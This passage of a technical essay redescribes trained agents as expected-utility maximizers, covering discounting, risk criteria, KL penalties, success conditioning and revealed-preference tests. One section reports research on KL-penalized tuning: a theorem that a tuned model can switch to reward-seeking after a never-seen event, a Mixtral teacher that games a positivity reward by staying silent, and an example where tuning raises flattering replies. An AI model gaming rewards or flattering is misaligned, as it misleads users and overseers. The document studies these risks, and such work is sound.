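They leave policy-gradient methods to later work, but the calculation for Newcomb's problem is short. The true slope of $5 + 5p$ is 5, which favours taking one box. The policy gradient theorem, applied as if the rewards did not depend on the policy, gives the value of one box minus the value of two, which is −5. Training on that estimate steadily moves the policy towards taking two boxes. The estimate omits the policy's effect on the predictor, which adds 10 to the slope. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent once, and training counts the copy's choice as a visit and credits it with the reward that follows, the copy contributes the missing 10 and the slope is 5 again.

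## Training objectives that are not expected rewards

In the cases so far, the training score was an expected sum of rewards. Designers often use other objectives, such as ones that penalize risk, reward variety, keep a model close to an earlier version of itself, or train it to imitate its own successful runs. An action-level redescription is usually still possible, but it needs either a utility that differs from the reward or an inaccurate world model.

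### Discounting as a belief that the run may end

Taken literally, discounting rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step is an expected utility with true beliefs. An equally good redescription leaves every reward at full value and changes the world model. Suppose the agent believes that after each step the run ends with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever it does. It then expects to reach step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, and its expected undiscounted total is

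$$\sum_t P(\text{still running at } t)\; E[r_t] = \sum_t \gamma^t\, E[r_t].$$

The two redescriptions agree about every policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the belief is that a run has a 1% chance of ending at each step, so an average run lasts 100 steps.

Engineers can choose a discount factor $\gamma$ based on the probability that a process lasts a given time. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process that a controller samples every hour and that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. The matching $\gamma$ is about 0.999998. A factor of 0.99 would imply that the process lasts four days on average.

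Under either redescription, the agent would take the same loans. An impatient agent borrows because repayment is far off, and an agent that expects the run to end borrows because it may never have to repay. The two agents would choose differently if they could reduce the risk of the run ending. Suppose each earns a reward of 1 per step and can give up some reward for a shield that halves any such risk. An agent that believes the run has a 1% chance of ending at each step expects the shield to raise its total reward from 100 to 200, so it would give up almost 100 for it. An impatient agent that knows the run is in no danger would give up nothing. If training never offered a shield, we can't tell from the training score which of the two agents we have.

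The equivalence also requires the chance of termination to be the same for every state and action. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that a constant $\gamma$ may misrepresent environments where this chance varies. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that discounting changes which policy is best when training episodes end as soon as the agent succeeds or fails. Suppose one policy succeeds at step 10 with probability 0.90 and another at step 20 with probability 0.95. At $\gamma = 0.99$ they score 0.81 and 0.78, so training selects the less reliable policy, which would be the right choice for an agent that believed each step carried a 1% chance of termination.

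An agent might also be unsure how high the risk is. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that uncertainty about a constant risk produces hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount per step shrinks for more distant rewards. If an agent starts with an exponential distribution over possible risk rates, with a mean of 1% per step, it expects to reach step $t$ with probability $1/(1+t/100)$. After 100 safe steps its estimate of the risk falls to 0.5%, so it becomes more patient. An agent that simply has hyperbolic preferences, and always measures delays from the present, does not become more patient with experience.

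### Risk aversion as curved utility or as pessimism

A designer who dislikes risk can replace the expected payoff $E_p[X]$ with the exponential criterion

$$C_k(X) = -\frac1k \log E_p\big[e^{-kX}\big],$$

where $p$ is the true distribution and $k>0$ sets the aversion to risk. $C_k$ is a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is worth exactly as much as the gamble. For a fair coin that pays 0 or 10, with $k = 0.1$, it is $-10\log\big(\tfrac12(1+e^{-1})\big)$, or about 3.8.

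Since the logarithm doesn't affect the ranking, the agent maximizes the expectation of $-e^{-kX}$. This is ordinary expected utility with true beliefs and a curved utility function, and it always leads to the same choices as the criterion.

The pessimistic reading comes from rewriting the same quantity. Let $Z = E_p[e^{-kX}]$, and define tilted beliefs $q^*(x) = p(x)e^{-kx}/Z$, which shift probability towards low payoffs. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $KL(q\|p)$ measures how far beliefs $q$ are from $p$. It is the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Substituting the definition of $q^*$ gives, for any $q$,

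$$E_q[X] + \frac1k KL(q\|p) = -\frac1k\log Z + \frac1k KL(q\|q^*).$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $q = q^*$, so

$$C_k(X) = \min_q \Big\{ E_q[X] + \frac1k KL(q\|p)\Big\}.$$

It is as if an adversary chose the agent's beliefs to make the gamble look bad, subject to a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. For the coin, the tilted probability of 0 is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73. The coin is worth 2.69 under that belief, and adding the penalty of 1.11 gives 3.80.

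*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) treats this as one member of a family indexed by $k$. At $k=0$, the value of a gamble is its expected payoff, and as $k$ grows, the value approaches the worst payoff. Negative values of $k$ describe an optimist, and the value approaches the best payoff as $k$ becomes more negative.

The penalty makes the pessimistic reading inexact. An action-level maximizer compares all its actions under one set of beliefs, whereas the adversary chooses new beliefs for each action. The tilted beliefs $q^*$ work only if they form a saddle point with the policy, which means that $q^*$ minimizes the penalized value of the chosen policy and that this policy is best among all policies under $q^*$. If the beliefs concern things the agent cannot influence, the penalty under $q^*$ is the same for every policy and drops out.

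Suppose the agent chooses between the coin and a sure amount. The tilted beliefs are those for the option it chooses, and a sure amount causes no tilt.

| Sure amount on offer | What the criterion selects | What is best under the tilted beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.69 | Coin | Coin |
| 2.69 to 3.80 | Coin | Sure amount |
| 3.80 to 5 | Sure amount | Coin |
| Above 5 | Sure amount | Sure amount |

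In the middle two rows, an agent that acts on the tilted beliefs picks the wrong option. If the agent can split its stake, a saddle point does exist, because the value is linear in the stakes and convex in the beliefs. With 3 on offer, the agent puts 85% of its stake on the coin. The tilted probability of 0 is then exactly 0.7, which makes both options worth 3.

Curved utility and pessimism predict different behavior when the agent can choose which side to bet on. An agent that gives tails a probability of 0.73 should prefer to bet on tails, but one with curved utility doesn't care which side it gets. The pessimistic reading therefore works only if the belief switches whenever the bet does. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2024) accepts this kind of switching in its model of the optimist, who picks a belief along with each action and may therefore hold contradictory beliefs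 about different actions. The paper also shows that if the penalty for distorting beliefs uses the chi-squared distance instead of the KL divergence, and is weighted heavily enough, the optimist maximizes the mean payoff plus a multiple of its variance.

When a task has several steps, maximizing a curved utility of total reward usually requires memory of past rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a choice between a safe €50 and a risky action that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the risk only if they have already earned €1,000. A policy that sees only the current state can fall short because the best action depends on past rewards. Exponential utility is an exception when rewards are undiscounted, because $e^{-k(\text{past}+\text{future})}$ splits into a past factor and a future factor,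 and the past factor is the same for every action. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that if transitions are deterministic, the curve does not affect which policies are best, so attitudes to risk cannot be inferred from behaviour in such an environment.

### Objectives that depend on visit frequencies

Some objectives score how a policy spreads its time over states and actions. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted if the objective discounts them. Expected return is proportional to $\sum r(s,a)\,d_\pi(s,a)$, which is linear in $d_\pi$. Designers who want an agent to explore may instead maximize the entropy $-\sum d_\pi \log d_\pi$, which is highest when the agent spreads its time evenly.

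Entropy of this kind is not an expected utility of runs. An agent that always visits room A has entropy 0, and so does one that always visits room B. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start of each run to choose between the rooms has entropy $\log 2$. An expected utility would give this agent the average of the other two values, which is 0.

The optimal policy still has a redescription with true beliefs. Suppose $d^*$ maximizes a concave objective $F$ over all achievable frequencies. The agent can mix any two policies, so it can move a small step $\varepsilon$ from $d^*$ towards any other achievable $d$. The score changes by

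$$\varepsilon\,\nabla F(d^*)\cdot(d-d^*) + O(\varepsilon^2),$$

and since $d^*$ is best, the first term can't be positive. So if we take the gradient $\nabla F(d^*)$ as a reward function, no policy earns more than the optimal one.

Maximizing this reward may barely restrict the choice of policy. For entropy, the reward is $-\log d^* - 1$. If the agent can spread its time evenly, $d^*$ is the same everywhere, so the reward is constant and every policy maximizes it. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that no other choice of reward fixes this in general. Every reward function on states and actions has a deterministic optimal policy, but in some environments every policy that maximizes entropy has to randomize, so no reward function there has the same set of optimal policies as the entropy objective. The paper's training method therefore keeps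 changing the reward in response to the policies so far, and the average of those policies approaches the optimum.

Even a reward that isn't constant can give wrong predictions. Suppose an agent can go left to room A, or right into a corridor that leads to room B 90% of the time and room C 10% of the time. Each run ends when the agent reaches a room. The agent maximizes entropy over rooms by going left 42% of the time. The gradient of the entropy, leaving out the constant −1, gives rewards of 0.87 for A, 0.65 for B and 2.85 for C, so left and right have the same expected reward. Suppose the corridor then changes and leads to C half the time. Under the old rewards, going right has an expected reward of 1.75, so the redescription predicts that the agent will always go right. An agent that still maximizes entropy goes left a third of the time.

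In *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024) use an equivalent description that still holds after such changes. They imagine a huge population of agents in which the reward for being in a state depends on how often the population visits it. No single agent can affect those frequencies, and the optimal policy is an equilibrium in which each agent does as well as it can given what the others do. Each agent is an action-level maximizer, but its reward depends on the policy it follows.

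A similar effect occurs when developers train language models on problems with checkable answers. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that several common algorithms maximize the average of $h(p)$ over the training questions, where $p$ is the model's chance of answering a question correctly. For REINFORCE, the basic algorithm, $h(p) = p$, so the objective is ordinary expected reward. $h$ is close to $\log p$ for training on correct answers found by rejection sampling, and close to $\arcsin\sqrt p$ for GRPO. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with $\log p$ as the objective, by analogy with ordinary supervised training.

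The gradient weights each question by the slope $h'(p)$. For $\log p$ the slope is $1/p$, so a question the model answers correctly 10% of the time gets nine times the weight of one it answers correctly 90% of the time. We can describe this weighting as a false belief that hard questions come up more often, or as a higher utility for solving them. The weights don't change the best answer to any single question, and they matter only because questions share parameters. They also change as the model improves, so the belief or utility has to change too.

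### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

When developers fine-tune a language model on a reward, they often add a penalty for departing from the model they started with. For a complete output $x$, reward $r(x)$ and reference policy $\pi_0$, the objective is

$$E_\pi[r(x)] - \beta\, KL(\pi\|\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The algebra from the risk criterion works here too. Let $\pi^*(x) = \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Then

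$$E_\pi[r(x)] - \beta\, KL(\pi\|\pi_0) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, KL(\pi\|\pi^*),$$

so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Suppose the reference model gives a plain reply with probability 0.9 and a flattering one with probability 0.1, the rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta = \tfrac12$. The flattering reply's weight grows by a factor of $e^2$, and its probability rises to 0.45.

An agent that maximized $r$ alone would always flatter. To get an expected utility maximizer that behaves like $\pi^*$, we could include the penalty in the reward, giving $r(x) - \beta\log\big(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x)\big)$. At the optimum, this equals $\beta\log Z$ for every output (0.247 for both replies in the example). If we hold the reward fixed at these values, it is another constant reward, so every policy maximizes it.

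A softmax reading is more informative. In this reading, each output has a utility of $r(x) + \beta\log\pi_0(x)$, plus random noise that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution with scale $\beta$, an agent that always picks the output with the highest total chooses each output with the probability $\pi^*$ gives it. The utility now includes a preference for outputs that are more probable under the reference model, and the policy depends on the reward and $\beta$ only through their ratio.

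Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, prefer to describe $\pi^*$ as a Bayesian posterior rather than as a maximizer. The prior over texts is $\pi_0$, and the reward provides the evidence, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. They argue that training on reward alone collapses the model onto a few top-scoring texts, while some methods that minimize a divergence but aren't reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that minimizing the divergence explains why the method works, and that calling it reinforcement learning is a redescription that happens to be correct for one special reward. Their argument is about the whole distribution of outputs, and it doesn't rule out that the tuned model seeks reward where the prior allows it.

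*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines how much room a KL penalty leaves the tuned model. The reference model usually imitates people whom the designers trust to avoid certain bad outcomes. Training the imitator makes $KL(\text{trusted}\|\text{imitator})$ small, and the penalty makes $KL(\text{tuned}\|\text{imitator})$ small. Even when both are small, $KL(\text{tuned}\|\text{trusted})$ can be infinite. This happens if the trusted people never take some action, but the imitator and the tuned model each give it a tiny probability.

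Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about people and gives more prior probability to those with shorter programs. Any hypothesis can be extended with "but after event $E$, do whatever scores well". If $E$ has never happened, the original and extended hypotheses have predicted all the data equally well, so the imitator can give the original more probability only because its program is shorter, and must leave some probability on the extended one. After $E$, a tuned model can therefore switch to near-optimal reward-seeking at a penalty that depends only on the length of the addition. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends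 to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this on the language model Mixtral. The tuned model played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total KL divergence from the untuned model was capped for each conversation of 256 tokens. With a cap of 20 nats (units of natural logarithm), it learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, and staying silent afterwards added very little. A cap of 10 nats produced the same tendency less reliably. Ten nats correspond to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even this fraction of real teachers would behave that way. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untuned model to the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

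The experiment supports the claim that tuning can amplify simple behaviour that people wouldn't show, with only a small KL penalty. It doesn't test whether near-optimal behaviour is simple *because* it is near-optimal, which the theorem also requires, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this. Under the softmax reading, $\log\pi_0(x)$ is therefore a preference for what the imitator can't rule out. In new situations, where predictions matter most, this differs from a preference for what people do.

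Changing the measure of distance may make things worse. Under a limit on total variation distance, only reward-maximizing actions gain probability, even if the reference policy imitates people perfectly. Cohen and colleagues instead propose making the imitator pessimistic. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. With high probability, a policy that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the trusted people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

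### Imitating success

Some methods improve a policy without estimating the values of actions. One collects the policy's runs, keeps the successful ones and trains the policy to imitate them. A related method labels each run with its return, trains a network to predict actions from states and returns, and then gives the network a high return as input when choosing actions. The Decision Transformer is the best-known example of this second method.

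Suppose the data come from an agent that half the time chose an option that always returns 5, and half the time chose a gamble with a 10% chance of returning 10 and otherwise nothing. The agent gambled in every run that returned 10, so a network that predicts its actions given a return of 10 always gambles. The network's average return is therefore 1, although it could have gotten 5 by choosing the sure option.

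In general, Bayes' rule gives the conditioned policy

$$\pi_+(a|s) = \pi_0(a|s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the probability of success after taking $a$ in $s$ under the data-collecting policy $\pi_0$, and $V(s)$ is the probability of success from $s$. Conditioning also changes the apparent dynamics. The probability of reaching $s'$ becomes $p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')/Q(s,a)$, which favours lucky transitions. In the example, the gamble's chance of winning rises from 0.1 to 1. So we can redescribe the policy as an action-level maximizer with the true payoffs and a belief that it will win. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the same problem in methods that treat control as inference, where the policy assumes an unrealistic degree of control over the dynamics. Its correction is to hold the dynamics at their true values and fit only the policy,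 which leads back to objectives with an entropy or KL term.

Alternatively, the beliefs could be true and the utility could be 1 for a return of 10 and 0 for anything else. A second gamble shows that neither redescription is exact. Suppose it has a 60% chance of returning 10, and the data contain both gambles equally often. An agent that is certain it would win either gamble has no preference between them. An agent with the all-or-nothing utility always takes the better one, but the conditioned policy takes it only six times in seven. An exact description must include $\pi_0$. The conditioned policy is the softmax policy of the previous section, with $\log Q(s,a)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1$.

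Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove in *You Can't Count on Luck* that, with unlimited data, a conditioned policy reliably reaches its goal if and only if conditioning on the goal leaves the predicted transitions unchanged. The policy is therefore reliable exactly when its redescription needs no optimistic distortion of the dynamics. Their correction, ESPER, sorts runs into clusters so that knowing a run's cluster doesn't help predict what the environment will do, then labels each run with its cluster's average return. On a gambling task where the best policy earns 1.0, ESPER earned 1.0 and ordinary return conditioning earned −0.02. On the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 out of 1 and ordinary return conditioning scored 0.57.

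Another correction changes the definition of success. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) scales returns to between 0 and 1 and labels each run a success with probability equal to its scaled return. In the example, the sure 5 counts as a success half the time and the gamble a tenth of the time. Imitating the successes raises the share of the sure option from 1/2 to 5/6 and the average return from 3 to 4.33. Russo proves that exact conditioning on such labels never makes a policy worse, but it may barely change the policy. If two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, one round from an even split closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy.

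Using a return threshold can be faster and riskier. If success means a return of at least 5, the sure option's share rises to 10/11 and the average return rises to 4.64, better than with Russo's labels. If success means at least 6, the policy always chooses the gamble. Russo found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 actions, where moderately high thresholds helped and very high ones led to volatile actions with poor average returns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that asking for a return far above any in the data requires the policy to extrapolate, and the training objective doesn't constrain what the policy then does.

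The problem only partly applies to language models. Russo notes that in text generation the next state is just the text so far plus the chosen token, so there are no lucky transitions to imitate. Paster and colleagues point out that conversations are different, because the model does not control the user's replies.

But even when transitions are deterministic, conditioning on success can distort a policy's implied belief about its own later actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds win a reward of 1, a heart on the first pick wins 1 with probability ½ whatever follows, and any other sequence gets 0. Among players who choose at random, those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time and those who start with a heart win half the time.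 A policy that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two times in three. It makes this first pick as if a less competent player will make the later ones, although after a first diamond it would always pick two more and win.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating the procedure on the policy's own runs fixes this. In the game, the probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1. When a victory-conditioned network moved first in tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83, with a draw counting as half a win. The theorem guarantees a policy with the highest probability of success, however success is defined. If success means a return of exactly 10, the retrained agent will still gamble rather than take the sure 5, even if it accurately believes that it will probably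 lose.

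## Which choices fit some utility function

So far we knew the training objective, and most of each redescription came from it. An observer who sees only a system's choices has to infer a utility function from them and, where chance is involved, beliefs as well. The main tool for this is the representation theorem. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains that such a theorem has the form "behaviour satisfies these axioms if and only if some objective rationalizes it". The objective can be a utility function, a set of probabilities or both, and it rationalizes the choices if it makes every one of them a best choice. At least one objective of the given kind therefore rationalizes the choices if they satisfy all the axioms, and none does if they violate even one.

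The classic theorems start from different assumptions. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), de Finetti takes money as the utility and derives probabilities, von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given and derive a utility, and Savage derives both.

### Preferences over everything

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities. It has four axioms:

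- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a 30% chance of A is better than a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both lotteries, and likewise for any other percentage above zero.

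An agent satisfies these axioms exactly when we can assign each outcome a utility such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To construct these utilities, we give the best outcome 1 and the worst 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees that some lottery over the best and worst outcomes is equally good, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent, which reduces the whole lottery to one over the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in this reduced lottery is the original lottery's expected utility. We can multiply all the utilities by the same positive number or add the same constant to each, but no other change is allowed.

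Savage's theorem (1954) does not assume that probabilities are given. Its agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. The ranking must be complete and transitive. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome must not affect which act is better. If the agent prefers one outcome to another, it must do so in every state it considers possible. If it would rather bet on rain than on snow for a small prize, it must also prefer to bet on rain for a large one. It must strictly prefer at least one act to another. The other two axioms are technical. One requires that the agent can divide the states into events so small that changing an act's outcome on any one of them never reverses a strict preference, and the other covers acts with infinitely many outcomes.

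The result is a single probability measure and a utility that is again unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The probabilities are unique only if an outcome's utility doesn't depend on the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* add that the derived probabilities and utilities need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and that another formula might fit the agent's psychology better.

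A policy supplies far fewer preferences than these theorems require. The controller that couldn't see its pump could only run it or repair it. Savage's theorem also requires the controller to rank an act that earns 0 if the pump is sound and 4 if it is worn, although neither of its actions has those payoffs. With ten states and ten outcomes, there are ten billion acts to rank. Echenique and Saito (2015) point out in the supplement to *Savage in the Market* that Savage's divisibility axiom requires infinitely many states. Andrews notes that some axioms, such as continuity, have no content for a finite collection of options.

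### De Finetti's bets

Suppose an agent states probabilities for finitely many events and will take either side of any bet at those odds. It assigns 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. Someone sells it two tickets for 0.60 each, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it doesn't. The agent spends 1.20 and gets 1 back whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book.

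De Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists against the stated probabilities if and only if they extend to a probability measure over all combinations of the events. Each possible case can be represented as a point with one coordinate per event, 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The two cases here are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A probability measure produces a weighted average of these points, so coherent answers lie on the segment between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) is off the segment, so a line separates it from the segment, and the line's coefficients are the stakes of bets that guarantee a profit. Andrews proposes measuring incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, which is 0.10 in this example.

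Coherent answers may still leave much of the agent's world model undetermined. For example, an agent that assigns probability ½ to each of two events may believe that they always happen together or that they never do.

### Afriat's theorem

Afriat's theorem (1967) concerns utility without probabilities. Its data are purchases, in which an agent facing prices $p_t$ buys a bundle of goods $x_t$ at a cost of $p_t\cdot x_t$. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that a constant utility fits any such data. The theorem excludes constant utilities by requiring local non-satiation, which means that close to every bundle there is another that the agent likes better.

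If the agent buys $x_t$ when $x_s$ costs no more, it reveals that $x_t$ is at least as good. If $x_s$ costs strictly less, $x_t$ must be strictly better, because otherwise the agent could have bought something slightly better than $x_s$ with the money left over. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out any cycle of these comparisons in which at least one is strict.

Utility maximizers obviously satisfy GARP. Afriat proved the converse: if finitely many purchases satisfy GARP, then there are numbers $u_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$ such that, for all $s$ and $t$,

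$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x_s - x_t),$$

and the function

$$U(x) = \min_t\big[u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x-x_t)\big]$$

rationalizes the data. Here $u_t$ is the utility of the bundle $x_t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the value of an extra unit of money at that purchase. To see why $U$ works, evaluate it at $x_t$. The term for purchase $t$ equals $u_t$, and by the inequalities no other term is smaller, so $U(x_t)=u_t$. Any other bundle that the agent could have afforded makes that term $u_t$ or less, so its utility is no higher.

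This function is continuous, concave and strictly increasing. So if any locally non-satiated utility function fits the purchases, one with these three properties also fits, and no finite set of purchases can refute concavity alone.

Suppose an agent buys (2, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 2) at prices (1, 2). It spends 8 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 10, so there is no violation. Setting both $u_t$ to 0 and both $\lambda_t$ to 1 solves the inequalities and gives, for amounts $a$ and $b$ of the two goods,

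$$U(a,b) = \min(2a+b,\; a+2b) - 8.$$

The utility $ab$ fits the same purchases. But with 6 to spend at prices (3, 1), an agent with the first utility buys (0, 6), while an agent with $ab$ buys (1, 3). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) also notes that the recovered utility is only ordinal, so any increasing transformation of it fits equally well, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities allow only the zero and unit to change.

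### A violation and its score

If the two purchases are exchanged, the agent buys (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 4) at prices (1, 2). It spends 10 each time, when the other bundle would have cost 8. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, so the choices violate GARP. Afriat's inequalities would require $u_2 \le u_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - 2\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -2(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive.

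Real data usually contain some violation, so economists measure how far the choices are from fitting a utility function. The most common measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). For a given fraction $e$, a bundle counts as revealed worse only if it would have cost at most $e$ times what the agent spent. Lowering $e$ removes comparisons. The CCEI is the highest $e$ at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP or, if there is no highest value, the upper limit of the values that work. In the example, the rejected bundle costs 80% of what the agent spent, so the CCEI is 0.8.

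Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain what this number means. Whatever continuous and strictly increasing utility we attribute to the agent, it could have spent almost 20% less on at least one purchase and reached the same utility. We can choose a utility for which the possible saving is never materially more than 20%.

Many empirical papers say instead that such an agent wastes 20% of its income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste presupposes a goal the agent could have reached for less money, but no utility function fits the agent's choices. The savings needn't match the index either. In one of Echenique's examples, the CCEI is again 0.8, but one rejected bundle costs 80% of the amount spent and the other only 50%. Buying each bundle at the other's prices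 would have saved 35%. The index breaks a cycle at the comparison with the smallest saving, so it would still be 0.8 if the second bundle had cost 1%.

It can also miss how often an agent switches between conflicting tastes. Echenique imagines two consumers, each with two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows the same tastes in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Both score 0.8. Their scores differ on the Houtman-Maks index, which is the largest share of the purchases that some utility function fits. Alice scores 0.9 because leaving out one of her ten purchases makes the rest consistent. Bob scores 0.5 because each of his odd-numbered purchases conflicts with each of his even-numbered ones.

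The CCEI also depends on the prices. In an example of Echenique's with three goods, a consumer has one set of tastes on the first purchase and another on the second. The same two sets of tastes produce a CCEI of about 0.2 at one pair of prices and 1 at another. A high score is therefore weak evidence of consistency unless an inconsistent agent would have had a good chance of scoring low on the same budgets. There is also no natural pass mark. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95, for what he called "sentimental reasons".

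A CCEI of 1 does not guarantee that GARP holds. Suppose an agent buys (2, 2) at prices (1, 1), when (1, 3) costs the same, and buys (1, 3) at prices (1, 2), when (2, 2) is cheaper. These choices violate GARP, but multiplying the budgets by any $e$ below 1 removes the tie, so the CCEI is still 1. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) proves that the Houtman-Maks index equals 1 only when GARP holds. Andrews shows that a tester who draws the prices independently from continuous distributions will almost surely avoid such ties if the agent always spends its whole budget.

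### One belief for every purchase

In Afriat's theorem, the agent knows what it is buying. To test expected utility, we can treat the goods as claims that each pay 1 in a particular state of the world, so a bundle lists what the agent will receive in each state. Echenique and Saito asked when such purchases fit a single set of beliefs $\mu_s$ and a single concave, increasing utility of money $u$. Concavity means that the agent is risk-averse or risk-neutral.

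If $u$ is smooth and the agent buys some of every claim, the best purchase satisfies

$$\mu_s\, u'(x_{t,s}) = \lambda_t\, p_{t,s},$$

where $x_{t,s}$ is the payoff that purchase $t$ provides in state $s$, and $p_{t,s}$ is the price of that claim. The observer sees only the payoffs and prices. The axiom eliminates everything else.

The Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility (SARSEU) applies to lists of any number of payoff pairs, each pairing a larger payoff with a smaller one. The two payoffs may come from different states or different purchases, but each state must appear as often on the larger side of the list as on the smaller side, and so must each purchase. Each pair has a price ratio, which is the price of the claim with the larger payoff divided by the price of the claim with the smaller payoff. SARSEU requires the product of these ratios to be at most 1 for every such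 list.

An expected utility maximizer with concave utility satisfies this axiom. Concavity makes $u'$ no higher at the larger payoff than at the smaller one, so the product of the ratios of $u'$ is at most 1. The equation above lets us replace each $u'$ with $\lambda_t p_{t,s}/\mu_s$. Because the list is balanced, the $\lambda$s and $\mu$s cancel, so the product of the price ratios is also at most 1. Echenique and Saito prove the harder converse, that any finite data satisfying SARSEU fit some beliefs and some concave utility, and give an efficient algorithm for checking the axiom.

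Their supplement contains a two-state case that passes GARP and fails SARSEU:

| Purchase | Prices of claims on states 1 and 2 | Payoffs bought |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Second | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

At the first purchase's prices, the first bundle cost 8 and the second would have cost 17. The only revealed preference is for the second bundle over the first, so GARP holds. But in the first purchase the agent bought more of the claim on state 1, although it cost one and a half times as much as the claim on state 2. A risk-averse agent does that only if it thinks state 1 is at least one and a half times as likely as state 2, a probability of at least 0.6. In the second purchase it bought more of the claim on state 2 at equal prices, so it must give state 1 a probability of at most 0.5, and no single belief satisfies both conditions. The product in SARSEU is $\tfrac32\cdot 1 = 1.5$.

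Either purchase alone would fit expected utility. If the true probability of state 1 is ½, the first purchase requires a distortion of at least 0.1, while the second requires none. Echenique and Saito note that everything becomes rationalizable once beliefs may change from one problem to the next, so the test rules out choices only because it requires a single belief. A tester who knows the probabilities can apply a stricter test by requiring the agent to use them. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique 2019) explains that the tester then divides each price by the probability of its state and no longer needs to balance the states in the list. The first purchase fails this test by itself.

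SARSEU is stricter than GARP because it compares payoffs state by state, whereas GARP compares only whole bundles. Expected utility adds up a separate contribution from each state, which restricts choices even when there is no disagreement about probabilities. Suppose an agent buys payoffs (2, 2) in states 1 and 2 at prices (1, 2), then (8, 0) at prices (1, 1). These choices satisfy GARP because the agent couldn't afford (8, 0) the first time. But the agent buys no state 2 payoff the second time, even though it has more to spend and that payoff has become cheaper. No combination of beliefs and concave utility is consistent with both purchases.

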